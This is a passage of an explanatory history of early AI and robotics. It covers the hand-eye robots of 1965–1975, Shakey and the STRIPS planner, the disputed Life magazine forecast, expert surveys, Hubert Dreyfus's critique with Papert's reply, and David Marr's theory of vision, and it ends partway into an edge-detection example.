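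Timetabling and scheduling programs still use the idea. Suppose a school must hold its mathematics exam on an earlier day than its physics exam, and each can be on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Physics cannot be on Monday and mathematics cannot be on Wednesday, so the program removes both options before it tries any timetable. If another rule excludes mathematics on Monday, mathematics must be on Tuesday, which leaves only Wednesday for physics.

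## What could the laboratory robots of 1965 to 1975 do, and what was promised for them?

By the mid-1960s a few laboratories had connected a camera and a mechanical arm to the same computer, which was called a hand-eye system. Vision errors mattered more in these systems than in programs that only labelled lines, because the arm would miss a block if the computer had its position wrong. By 1973 such robots had copied small structures of blocks, solved a puzzle with coloured cubes, and assembled toys and a water pump. These were demonstrations, and most needed less vision than a film of the result would suggest, because people had arranged the parts beforehand or the robot found its way by touch. Forecasts at the time mostly assumed that computer vision would soon improve enough to make such help unnecessary.

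### Arms that built things

In MIT's best-known demonstration, in December 1970, a robot looked at a small structure of children's blocks and built a copy of it from spare blocks elsewhere on the table. One program reduced the camera picture to lines. Others grouped the lines into separate blocks and worked out the size and position of each, partly by assuming that it rested on the table or on another block. The system then found matching spare blocks and stacked them from the bottom up. MIT's tower-building programs of 1965–1966 had needed every block in full view under clear light. Minsky and Papert explained in their 1973 proposal that the newer system could handle blocks that partly hid one another.

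The copying robot could still handle only plain blocks with flat faces. It made mistakes when there were shadows, and Minsky and Papert conceded that the older work had treated shadows as "embarrassing complications". By 1973 they thought years of work had shown that no line-finder built on a single idea "can work in realistic environments".

Stanford's first arm, acquired in 1966, came from a hospital that made artificial limbs. Earnest (1973), in *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*, records that by the spring of 1967 the system could find blocks scattered on a table and sort them into stacks by size. The hydraulic arm that followed was "impressive (even frightening)" but hard on the equipment. In December 1970 the laboratory finally got an arm that suited research. Victor Scheinman had designed its joints so that a computer could quickly calculate the angles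 needed to reach a given position.

In 1971 the Stanford system solved Instant Insanity, a puzzle of four cubes with a colour on each face. The player must stack the cubes so that every side of the tower shows all four colours. Each cube has 24 possible orientations, which gives 24⁴, or 331,776, combinations. That is enough to frustrate most people, but it was a small search for a computer even then. Most of the robot's work was finding the cubes, telling the colours apart, and turning each cube to see the faces the camera had missed.

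Assembling the water pump was closer to a real factory job. The tools had fixed places, a feeder supplied the screws, and the pump's body and cover lay on a pallet. A vision program located the body, and the arm moved it against stops, which set its exact position for the remaining steps. The arm put two pins into the screw holes to guide the gasket and the cover into line. The program used the camera to check the gasket but found the cover by touch, on the assumption that it lay within about a quarter of an inch of its proper place. The arm then picked up a power screwdriver, drove two screws, removed the pins, drove four more screws, and tested whether the pump's impeller turned freely.

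The program for all this was ten commands long, because each command stood for a longer routine. Earnest argued that the system was more than a special-purpose demonstration, since programmers could use the same language for other jobs and adapt the control program to other arms. That seems fair for the arm, but Earnest admitted that the vision programs were "strictly special purpose programs which have no general interest".

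Edinburgh's Freddy II, finished in 1973, dealt with more disorder than either American system. An operator tipped the parts of a toy car or boat onto a table in a heap. The robot's hand hung from a fixed frame, so the table moved underneath it. Freddy examined the heap through its cameras and tried to pick out a part it recognised, or at least something it could grip. If that failed, it pushed its hand through the heap to spread the parts out. It recognised loose parts by their outlines, set them down in a standard layout, and then assembled the toy by feel.

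Freddy's builders had to teach it how to assemble a toy car. The team, which included Pat Ambler, Harry Barrow and Robin Popplestone, reported that a new toy required an hour or two of showing the robot the parts and a day or two of programming the assembly, which was impressively quick for 1973. The robot was slow, and an earlier version had needed several minutes of computing to recognise one isolated object, such as a cup or a hammer. The project lost much of its support after the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a critical report on AI to Britain's Science Research Council.

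In both the pump and the toy assemblies, vision only had to bring the parts to a known place, and the robot used touch and fixtures to finish the job. MIT was also moving toward using touch. David Silver had used a force-sensing wrist there to turn cranks and screw on nuts, work that the laboratory had put off for years because usable vision was so hard to achieve. In 1974 Hirochika Inoue, a visitor from Japan, used force feedback to make the MIT arm fit a bearing together with a very fine clearance. Jobs like these required little information about how objects looked, provided that somebody had specified what the objects were and roughly where they were.

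### MIT's milestones for 1976

In their 1973 proposal, Minsky and Papert applied their soft three-year deadline to a list of milestones, all due in mid-1976. They committed most firmly to repairing the circuit board. "We are sure that it is in the state of the art," they wrote, although their vision system still handled only flat-faced blocks.

Another milestone was to make a cup of instant coffee. Robert Woodham, a student, had planned this in some detail. Cups, a coffee pot, sugar cubes, a cream pitcher and a spoon would stand on a table in no particular arrangement. A person would ask for coffee with or without cream and sugar, and the robot would pour, add and stir. It would track the dark edge of the liquid rising in the cup and stop pouring in time. It would also have to detect whether a cup had fallen over or was already full. Woodham believed that the existing vision system could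 "easily be modified" to handle these objects, but planned to start with flat-sided cups and pots.

Two milestones depended on SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that carried out typed English orders in a simulated world of blocks. Minsky and Papert thought that having SHRDLU pass commands to a real arm and camera would be easy and not very significant. They wanted a person to be able to give the vision program useful advice in English, such as to look harder at the shadow beside a tall block. They expected the further step of teaching it new skills in English to be much harder.

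| Milestone in the 1973 proposal | By mid-1976 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a diode on an unfamiliar board, on an order in ordinary English | Not met | Not in routine use by December 2026 |
| Interpret badly lit scenes with the help of their shadows | Met only for line drawings of blocks | General scenes in the 2010s, by other methods |
| Use advice in English while looking at a scene | Not met | Models combining text and images, in the 2020s |
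| Make instant coffee on a randomly arranged table | Not met | Café robots from the late 2010s, with fixed equipment |
| Follow the movements of a person learning a skill | Not met | Body tracking in a consumer product, 2010 |
| Describe a cartoon or stick-figure sketch in words | Not met | Chatbots that accept images, 2023 |

The last two were therefore about 34 and 47 years late. The coffee milestone is harder to date, because café robots meet its wording better than its purpose. Every cup and tap is in a fixed place, which removes most of what made Woodham's version interesting. Deployment of the diode repair is at least fifty years late.

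Minsky and Papert based their prediction on the view that intelligence consists of many separate parts, though fewer than the subsystems in an Apollo moon mission. They wrote that the topics their laboratory had already considered were "a significant fraction of what is necessary". If that had been true, it would have made sense to work for three years on combining existing programs. But most of those programs worked only for blocks, so each new milestone required new programs as well as new connections.

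Some of the people involved soon moved to narrower problems and got better results. Berthold Horn wrote a program that found the position and orientation of silicon chips so that a machine could attach wires to them. Woodham worked on detecting surface defects in metal castings, and invented a method that recovers the shape of a surface from several pictures taken under different lighting.

### How Shakey planned to move a box

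Mobile robots were rarer than robot arms. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* calls Shakey the first mobile robot able to perceive and reason about its surroundings, and dates the research to 1966–1972. Shakey was a motorised cart with a television camera, an optical range finder and feelers that detected collisions. Its computer was too big to fit on the cart, so it stood in another room and communicated by radio. Around 1970 SRI replaced the first computer, an SDS 940, with a larger PDP-10.

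The robot worked in carefully prepared rooms. They had plain floors and light walls with dark baseboards, which made the line between wall and floor stand out in the camera picture. The only furniture was a few large boxes and wedges, so a program could treat any other straight edge it found as part of a box, a wedge or a doorway.

Shakey's planner, STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, did not work on pictures at all. It worked on a list of statements about the rooms. Suppose that Shakey is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and a door connects them. Someone asks for the box to be in room 1. STRIPS describes each action by the statements that must be true before it and the changes it makes to the list:

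| Action | Must be true first | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the door from 1 to 2 | Robot in 1; door connects 1 and 2 | Robot in 1 | Robot in 2 |
| Push the box through the door from 2 to 1 | Robot in 2; box in 2; door connects 1 and 2 | Robot in 2; box in 2 | Robot in 1; box in 1 |

STRIPS starts from the goal, "box in 1". This is not on the list, so it searches for an action that would add it and finds the push. The push requires both the box and the robot to be in room 2. The box is already there but the robot is not, so "robot in 2" becomes a new goal. Going through the door would add it, and everything required for that is already true. STRIPS applies this action to its list and can then apply the push, which adds "box in 1". The plan is to go through the door and push the box back.

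SRI's earlier planner treated planning as a proof in formal logic, and the programmer had to state which facts each action left unchanged, such as that pushing one box does not move the others. With a hundred facts and ten actions, that could mean close to a thousand extra statements. STRIPS avoided this by listing the facts each action deleted and added, and assuming that whatever an action did not delete stayed true. In Fikes and Nilsson's tests, STRIPS took roughly one to two minutes to find plans of a few steps for tasks such as pushing three boxes together.

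To carry out a planned step such as "push the box through the door," lower-level programs had to bring Shakey to the correct side of the box, line it up with the doorway, and keep contact while pushing. Shakey estimated its position by counting the turns of its wheels, and errors added up as the wheels slipped. When the estimate became too uncertain, Shakey stopped and took a picture of a doorway or corner to correct it. If a box had moved and the list had not been updated, the list and any plan based on it were wrong. Another program therefore compared the list with the plan after each step, and could skip steps, repeat them, or have a new plan made. A job that would take a person a few minutes could take Shakey hours.

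The project's work on reasoning lasted well. Researchers still describe planning problems in much the same form as STRIPS used, and route-finding programs still use A*, a search method that Peter Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael developed for Shakey. One part of the vision work also lasted, a technique by Richard Duda and Hart for finding straight lines in a noisy picture. But Shakey's vision system as a whole could not work in an ordinary office, with its coats, cables and chair legs.

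SRI had aimed much higher. Its original funding proposal, excerpted on the robot-history page *Shakey*, set a long-range goal for 1970–1980 of automata that would gather, process and send back information "in a hostile environment", ultimately for automatic reconnaissance. This was a goal, not a forecast, and no such machine was in service by 1980. On a generous reading, the first was the Mars rover Sojourner in 1997, which avoided rocks by itself on the way to points that people on Earth had chosen.

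### The first electronic person

The public read a different account of the same robot in *Life* magazine's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), which described a visit to SRI. According to the article, a scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform. Shakey rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looked into each open room, and found the platform in the fourth. The platform was too high for its wheels, so it fetched a ramp from across the room. It detected that only one corner of the ramp was touching the platform, pushed the ramp straight, drove up and pushed the block off.

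Raphael, one of the project's leaders, denied that Darrach had seen any of this. Muehlhauser cites an interview in Pamela McCorduck's history of AI in which Raphael said the group was changing from one computer system to another during the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". Darrach's article is consistent with this account, because it gives the computer's capacity as more than 7 million bits. SRI's new PDP-10 held 196,608 words of 36 bits, or 7,077,888 bits, while the older computer held far less. Darrach was evidently describing the machine that the group was still installing.

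The ramp was real, though. In the same year Stephen Coles of SRI published a technical note on an experiment in which Shakey used a ramp to reach a box on a platform. Darrach may have heard or read about the experiment, or seen a film of it. The speed, the search along a corridor and the effortless corrections in his account made a slow experiment in a prepared room seem like the behaviour of a person. Muehlhauser quotes Daniel Crevier, another historian of AI, who wrote that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

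Darrach also claimed that Shakey could already work in warehouses, libraries and assembly lines with very little change, and that with the right equipment it could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth. He wrote that its creators needed only to add "a few equations" to make it recognise a familiar face every time. None of this was true in 1970. More than fifty years later, rovers on Mars still received regular instructions from Earth.

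The article is now best known for the disputed forecast it attributed to Minsky, that there would be a machine as intelligent as an average person "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, "play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", and within months it would reach genius level. According to Darrach, other researchers found the timetable somewhat wishful, and many said "give us 15 years", but all agreed that such a machine would come.

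According to McCorduck and Crevier, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal soon after the article appeared, although Muehlhauser did not find a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and claimed to have agreed with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's laboratory, that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. Raphael also objected to the article's quotations, telling McCorduck, "There were many direct quotes that were imaginary or completely out of context."

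Minsky's own writing from the time suggests that he was more optimistic than the later recollection implies, but less so than *Life* portrayed him. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", which suggests a date in the 1990s. In December 1970, a month after the article, Minsky and Papert told their sponsor that programs do well on puzzles and games but "hardly approach the competence of a small child" when a task requires an understanding of space, time or people's desires. It would be odd to believe that and still expect a machine to match an average adult by 1978. Minsky probably said something enthusiastic to Darrach, who probably exaggerated it.

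The forecast therefore counts as a failed prediction by *Life*, with a deadline at the end of 1978. Machines could not discuss Shakespeare and tell passable jokes until more than forty years after that. Greasing whatever car came into the garage was still a mechanic's job in December 2026.

### What the experts expected

A 1972 poll does not support Darrach's claim that everyone agreed. Donald Michie, who directed the Edinburgh work, asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty. Only one of these 63 people came close to the timetable in *Life*, and the 15 years that Darrach presented as cautious would have been among the earliest answers.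 The median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

Histories sometimes credit a second survey of this kind to Oscar Firschein and Stephen Coles. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* found that it is apparently a duplicate of Michie's, because Firschein and Coles had mentioned his results in a paper of their own. That paper, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), also contained a separate survey, which is more useful on robots and perception. It asked experts when particular products would exist as prototypes and when they would be sold commercially. Two of the four researchers worked at SRI, and they opened the paper by stating that machines were "still remote" from anything comparable to human thought.

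They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. They reported in IEEE Spectrum (1974) that 41 experts took part. They acknowledged that three rounds took about five hours of an expert's time and that some people answered half-heartedly. They also found it hard to give the better-informed answers more weight, because those who knew most tended to rate their own expertise modestly while novices overrated theirs.

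The experts expected prototypes of an industrial robot that could both see and handle parts by about 1980. They were right, but the forecast was fairly safe because General Motors had already demonstrated a system that used a camera to line up a car wheel with the studs on its hub, and the Edinburgh and Stanford assemblies were running. The article also describes the finished product as doing inspection and assembly in a wide variety of factories, but the prototypes of 1980 each handled only a few known parts under suitable lighting.

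The experts expected a system by the late 1970s that would automatically identify individuals by fingerprint, voice or face. When the forecast was made, programs could seldom tell apart more than 50 to 100 of any of these. How accurate the forecast was depends on which of the three counts. Police forces were using computers to search fingerprint files by the early 1980s, with people checking the matches, so for fingerprints the forecast was at most a few years off. Programs did not match people at comparing photographs of unfamiliar faces until about 2014, some 35 years after the forecast date.

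The third perceptual product was a "talking typewriter" that would take dictation at normal speed with no more errors than a human typist. The experts expected a prototype by the mid-1980s, but the best systems of that time required the speaker to pause between words. Dictation programs for continuous speech went on sale in 1997, but they still made far more errors than a typist. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported a system that made about as many errors as professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. The prototype was therefore thirty years late, if "mid-1980s" is taken to run to the end of 1986.

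The researchers who ran the survey explained in IEEE Spectrum that people use their impression of a whole scene to interpret its parts, whereas programs had to work from the parts to the whole and were "easily overwhelmed" by the number of possible interpretations. They concluded that the field was still far from solving the problems of perception. The dates they collected hardly reflect this. The experts expected the identification system slightly before a machine that could learn any new board game the way a person does, which they expected by 1980. The game-playing machine also came much later than predicted. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules, but it needed millions of practice games.

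## Did Hubert Dreyfus foresee where AI would struggle?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, thought the whole approach was wrong, whereas the experts surveyed in the early 1970s disagreed mainly about dates. He argued that seeing, speaking and moving do not depend on rules that a programmer could write down, so adding rules to a program would never produce them. He was largely right about rules, but he at first drew the much broader conclusion that no digital computer would make real progress on these tasks. Digital computers now do several of them well.

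According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, recruited Dreyfus as a consultant through his brother Stuart to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In the resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus likened AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

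### Where rules run out

Dreyfus saw early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving and translation, and he thought that pattern recognition had stalled almost from the start. He argued that programs did well where they could run through the possibilities one by one, but failed where people rely on other abilities. People take account of things at the edge of their attention, distinguish what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and tolerate ambiguity, settling the meaning of a phrase only as far as the occasion requires. For example, "Stand near me" means a different distance when said to a child in a crowd than when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

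Dreyfus's example of an open domain was betting on horses. A program given each horse's age, jockey and past results might do fairly well. But a race can also depend on a horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a recent quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program can't check every such fact, because there is no end to them, but if it ignores them all it will sometimes miss one that matters.

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) traced the field's optimism to four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain works like a set of on-off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to separate bits of information. The epistemological assumption is the weaker claim that someone can state rules that reproduce what people do, even if people don't follow those rules. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that make sense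 independently of one another, so a program can store them as a list. The last two matter most for robots, because a machine could work quite differently from a brain and still pick up a cup, provided someone could supply the rules and the facts.

### Skill without rules

Dreyfus took his alternative from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who worked in phenomenology, the school of philosophy that starts from how things appear in experience. On their account, people perceive things as already meaningful, rather than registering neutral facts and then interpreting them. A carpenter who is hammering attends to the job and notices the hammer's weight only if it is too heavy. Someone entering an ordinary room ignores the dust without deciding to, though a janitor would notice it.

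In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that perception works from the whole to the parts. A hazy layer on an apple looks like moisture if the apple seems fresh, and like dust if it seems to be wax. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither for a moment, because they are using the wrong expectation to make sense of the taste. Dreyfus thought such expectations depend on having a body that can move around and handle things, so people could do things "beyond the capacities of any heuristically programmed robot", meaning one that follows rules of thumb from a programmer.

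This left an obvious objection, which was that the skills might themselves consist of rules that people follow unconsciously. In the third edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus credits his brother with the answer. A beginner at chess applies rules about features that anyone can identify, such as the value of the pieces. With experience the player starts to notice a weak king's side, then to judge a position by what matters for a goal, and later to see where it is heading. A grandmaster usually just sees the right move. In the brothers' view the rules have dropped away by then, and to insist that they still operate unconsciously is like insisting that cyclists use invisible training wheels. (Economists have used a similar idea, tacit knowledge, to explain why some jobs resist automation.)

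This is a convincing description of how expertise feels, but it is weaker evidence about what the brain does, and weaker still about what a machine must do. Seymour Papert had already made that point in 1968, when he noted that his view of a clear blue sky contained no sign of the separate receptors in his retina.

### Papert's reply

In a 1967 paper on why computers need bodies, Dreyfus gave the example of MIT's hand-eye robot, which took minutes to pick up a block. A robot playing ping-pong would have to finish its calculations before the ball arrived, and he considered the outlook "not very promising". Papert answered in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that the delay came from a slow camera, which the MIT group had chosen because it made programs easier to write and change. The group had cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper was in press, and the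 same robot had already caught a ball.

Papert was right about speed. In the 1980s a robot at Bell Labs played table tennis against people on a small table. But he thought miniaturised military technology would be enough to build a ping-pong player, which looks too optimistic in hindsight. A Google DeepMind robot reached amateur level on a full-sized table only in 2024, when it won 13 of 29 matches.

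Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program by Richard Greenblatt, who took part in the 1966 vision project, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that his remark that no program could play "even amateur chess" had been a statement of fact, not a prediction. That is fair, but he had also predicted no significant progress in games like chess without a new kind of computer.

The theory behind that prediction had a technical flaw. Dreyfus put checkers among the tasks suited to computers and chess among those that were not, partly because a checkers program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert calculated that even with only five legal moves per turn, twenty moves give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences. Exploring them at a microsecond each would take three years. The two games differed in degree, and faster computers could overcome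 the difference.

Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the failures of very small ones, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Papert also refuted the horse-racing argument by pointing out that people miss decisive facts too. Much of the rest of his memo is abuse, but these two points have held up well.

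Papert's own expectations fared less well. He thought intelligence would come from a great deal of knowledge and definable operations on it, so he saw money and a shortage of talented people as the main obstacles. He placed the "romantic" researchers who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines at the opposite extreme from Dreyfus. The neural networks that finally learned to recognise cups start with random connection strengths and adjust them as they process examples, a method much closer to the one Papert mocked than to his own. Computing power did matter as much to their success as he suspected.

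The philosopher Bernard Williams criticised the 1972 book more calmly in The New York Review of Books, where he wondered how much its ageing examples of failure showed. Dreyfus conceded in a letter that past failures did not prove intelligent machines impossible, but said optimists had to show how the human context of language and action "can either be ignored or programmed". Machines later learned much of that context from enormous quantities of text, so researchers did not have to ignore it or program it.

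### Scoring the claims

Dreyfus never said that artificial intelligence was impossible in principle, but the kind of machine he ruled out changed over the years. In 1965 he ruled out digital computers in general. He allowed that one could in theory simulate a brain, but nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. In 1972 he usually specified a "heuristically programmed" digital computer. By 1992 his main target was symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence from stored facts and rules, and he wrote that even the failure of this approach did not prove it was impossible.

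A neural network running on an ordinary computer therefore refutes Dreyfus's 1965 claim but not his main claim of 1992. Both claims should be scored, since the earlier one made him famous.

| Task | What Dreyfus claimed | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play strong chess | 1965: little progress on digital computers | A program beat the world champion in 1997, mainly by search | Wrong, even for hand-written programs |
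| Translate ordinary language | 1965: out of reach of digital computers | In everyday use, with neural networks | Wrong about computers, right about hand-written rules |
| Recognise varied and distorted patterns | 1965: out of reach of digital computers | In everyday use since the 2010s, with neural networks | Wrong about computers, largely right about hand-written rules |
| Type from speech | 1972: further progress "unlikely" | Continuous dictation on sale in 1997; on a par with professional transcribers in a 2016 test | Wrong |
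| Handle everyday physical situations | 1972: out of reach of heuristically programmed robots | Many demonstrations, but no robot routinely does a household's varied chores alone | Right so far |
| Acquire common sense from hand-entered facts | 1992: the attempt would fail | No such system reads and learns as its builders hoped | Right |

Chess is the strongest evidence against his theory. Dreyfus had noticed that good players "zero in" on a promising part of the board before they calculate, and inferred that a program without this ability would have too many possibilities to consider. IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997 without it, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may well have described human players correctly, but that did not show that a machine needed the same ability.

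Dreyfus identified a real difficulty in speech recognition. Listeners hear the same sound as different phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, depending on the meaning they expect. He concluded that nobody knew how to begin building a general dictation machine. The successful programs did use expectations, but only crude statistical ones. They combined what a sound resembled with how likely each word was to follow the words before it.

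In vision, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, two of the researchers Dreyfus criticised, diagnosed the problem better than he did. They had written that the most important ability programs lacked was generating their own features, the properties by which a program tells one pattern from another. Dreyfus thought even this was too optimistic, because a program would still be checking features instead of grasping the whole. Yet features that networks learned for themselves were central to the advance of 2012.

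Dreyfus correctly predicted that AI would struggle with common sense. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter millions of everyday facts and rules by hand until the program could learn by reading. Lenat gave it a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus pointed out that people find relevant facts more easily when they know more about a situation, whereas a database gets slower to search as it grows. He expected the dream behind Cyc to be over by the end of the century. By then few researchers still expected general intelligence to come from such a database, though work on Cyc continued for much longer.

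### What he said about neural networks

Neural networks initially suited Dreyfus's argument very well, because they gave him a working answer to critics who had asked what intelligence could consist of if not rules. A designer gives a network examples of inputs with the correct outputs, and the network adjusts its connections until it can produce those outputs. In a *Daedalus* essay, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote that researchers who programmed rules took problem solving as their model of intelligence, while those who built neural networks took learning.

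By 1992 Dreyfus had doubts about neural networks too, and thought they might be "merely getting [their] deserved chance to fail". He mainly worried that a network might not generalise from its examples as a person would. He described an army network that seemed to have learned to pick out photographs of forests with tanks in them, until someone noticed that it was distinguishing the weather, because the tank pictures came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one. Nobody has found a record of this experiment, and it may be a legend, but the problem is real. In 2018 researchers testing a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays found that it often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and that such networks could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from.

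Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error using a signal of how well it is doing. A backgammon program had already reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But he objected that in everyday life somebody would have to write a rule for what counts as doing well, and that people have no such rule. This is still a serious difficulty in training household robots.

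He also addressed the question of size, which Papert had accused him of ignoring. He argued that the brain, with its hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, could gather statistics "on a scale far beyond current or foreseeable computers", so substantial progress with brain-inspired AI was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Dreyfus had assumed that a machine would need something like the brain's resources to get useful results. But twenty years later, the network behind the 2012 advance in recognising objects in photographs had about 60 million adjustable connections, less than a millionth as many as the brain.

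### Does a machine need a body?

The networks support Dreyfus's criticism of rules, but some of them are strong evidence against his claim about bodies. In one of Lenat's examples, "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", a reader knows that "it" is the dog. If the second sentence is instead "She pressed her nose up against it", then "it" is the window. Dreyfus thought that understanding such sentences draws on feelings and on practical knowledge of how to get closer to something behind a barrier. Language models now handle them routinely. Systems without bodies also translate, write programs and prove new mathematical theorems, so Dreyfus was wrong if he meant that a machine needed a body to do such things.

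A defender of Dreyfus could say that these systems' knowledge depends on the bodies of the people who wrote the text. A similar dispute had already arisen over Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she gained common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that could move through the world. In *Embedded or embodied*, Collins (1996) accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but put more weight on belonging to a society of language users than on having a particular body. Language models fit Collins's view better, although they learn from a society's writing without living in it. Even if they depend on other people's bodies, they evidently do not need bodies of their own.

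Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that an intelligent agent needs grounding, a consistent connection between its symbols and something outside them, but that it can get this in a purely digital environment. An agent that tries to earn money online, for example, finds out whether its methods work. The argument depends on their definition of intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They accept that intuition about the physical world may require a body, but do not count that intuition as necessary for intelligence. Dreyfus would hardly have agreed to leave it out, and it is what a robot in a kitchen needs.

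Dreyfus and Simon also disagreed about the order in which machines could gain human abilities. In 1972, well before Moravec and Brooks made the difficulty of bodily skill central to robotics, Dreyfus quoted Simon's admission that machines would have a flexible "central nervous system" long before they had flexible senses, hands or legs. Dreyfus agreed that the bodily side was the hardest, and found it ironic that computers did best at the abilities people had once thought uniquely human. But he suspected that the "higher" abilities grow out of the "lower" ones, so machines could not gain the higher ones first. So far, progress has mostly followed Simon's order, though decades later than he expected. Image recognition improved before fluent language, but machines were writing essays and proving theorems before anyone could rely on a robot to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

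## What did David Marr's theory of vision promise, and what came of it?

Dreyfus blamed the failures of early vision programs on their reliance on rules, but the British neuroscientist David Marr thought researchers had never worked out what a seeing machine has to compute. Marr joined MIT's AI laboratory in 1973, at the invitation of Minsky and Papert. He fell ill in late 1977, wrote up his theory sooner than he had planned, and died in 1980 at the age of 35. His book drew many researchers into the field. It set out a sequence of steps from a picture to a description of solid objects, but gave no date by which a machine would perform them all.

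### Why earlier programs had failed

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) wrote that in the 1960s "almost no one realized that machine vision was difficult", because people see so easily. Like Papert's 1966 plan, many programs began by dividing the picture into objects and background. Marr thought this goal had no precise meaning, since it was unclear whether a nose, a head, or a man on horseback should count as an object. Programs also couldn't reliably find the boundaries. In one of his photographs, part of the edge between two leaves was too faint to detect.

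Researchers had tried to fill such gaps with facts about particular scenes. Jay Tenenbaum and Harry Barrow's program, for instance, identified a black blob halfway up a picture of an office as a telephone because it was programmed with the facts that desks have telephones and that telephones are black. A general system of this kind would need an enormous stock of facts and a way to find the right one when needed. Minsky and Papert's heterarchy was meant to help with that. Marr wanted programs to rely instead on facts that hold in almost any scene, for example that most surfaces are smooth.

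Part of Marr's evidence came from a 1973 lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington. Some of her patients with damage to the right side of the brain could recognise a bucket from the side, but denied that it was a bucket when they saw it from above. Patients with damage to the left side often couldn't name an object or explain its use, but could show that they had grasped its shape, even from an unusual angle. Marr concluded that vision can work out an object's shape before anything identifies the object. That is a reasonable inference about people, but it doesn't show that a machine must work in the same order.

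Marr also thought the blocks world was the wrong simplification, because it made every part of vision easier at once without explaining any of them. He preferred to isolate a single ability. His model for this was the random-dot stereogram, which Bela Julesz invented in 1960. Each eye sees the same random dots, except that a patch of them is shifted slightly in one picture. Viewers see a square floating in front of the background. Since neither picture contains a recognisable object, the brain must be able to compute depth without recognising objects.

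### Three levels of explanation

Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level, which he called the computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition meets the requirements of a fair bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. The second level covers how the machine represents the numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The third is the hardware, which can differ even when the procedure is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil using the register's method.

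In stereo vision, the top-level problem is to find which point in the left eye's image matches which point in the right eye's. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio used two facts about the world to rule out false matches. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and depth usually changes gradually across a surface. They wrote two procedures based on these facts. Experiments with people suggested that the brain did not use the first but might use something like the second, and the computational theory stayed the same.

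Marr complained that AI researchers had treated a working program as a theory of its task. He thought neuroscientists had a similar problem, since they could find a brain cell that responds to hands and still not know how to program a hand detector.

### From a picture to a shape

Marr proposed three descriptions, each built from the one before:

- The primal sketch describes the picture itself, including its edges, bars, blobs and line endings, and the groups they form.
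- The 2½-dimensional sketch records which way each visible patch of surface faces, roughly how far away it is, and where surfaces end or fold. It covers only what the viewer can see from one position.
- The three-dimensional model describes an object's shape relative to the object's own axes, so the description stays the same when the viewer moves.

Stereo, motion, shading and texture contribute to the 2½-dimensional sketch. The three-dimensional model is a little like a stick figure with thickness. It represents a horse first as a single long shape, then as a trunk with a neck, head, legs and tail, each of which can have its own parts. To recognise the horse, a program compares its description with a catalogue of stored models, starting with general ones such as a four-legged animal.

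### Finding an edge

The first step was to find edges. Where a dark area meets a light one, brightness rises fastest in the middle of the change. The second derivative of brightness, which measures how the rate of change is changing, is therefore positive on the dark side and negative on the light side. The point where it passes through zero, called a zero-crossing, marks the edge. In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) smoothed the picture first so that fine texture would not produce many unwanted crossings.

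Suppose a row of eight pixels runs from a dark cloth onto a light one, and both have a fine weave that continues beyond the row:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
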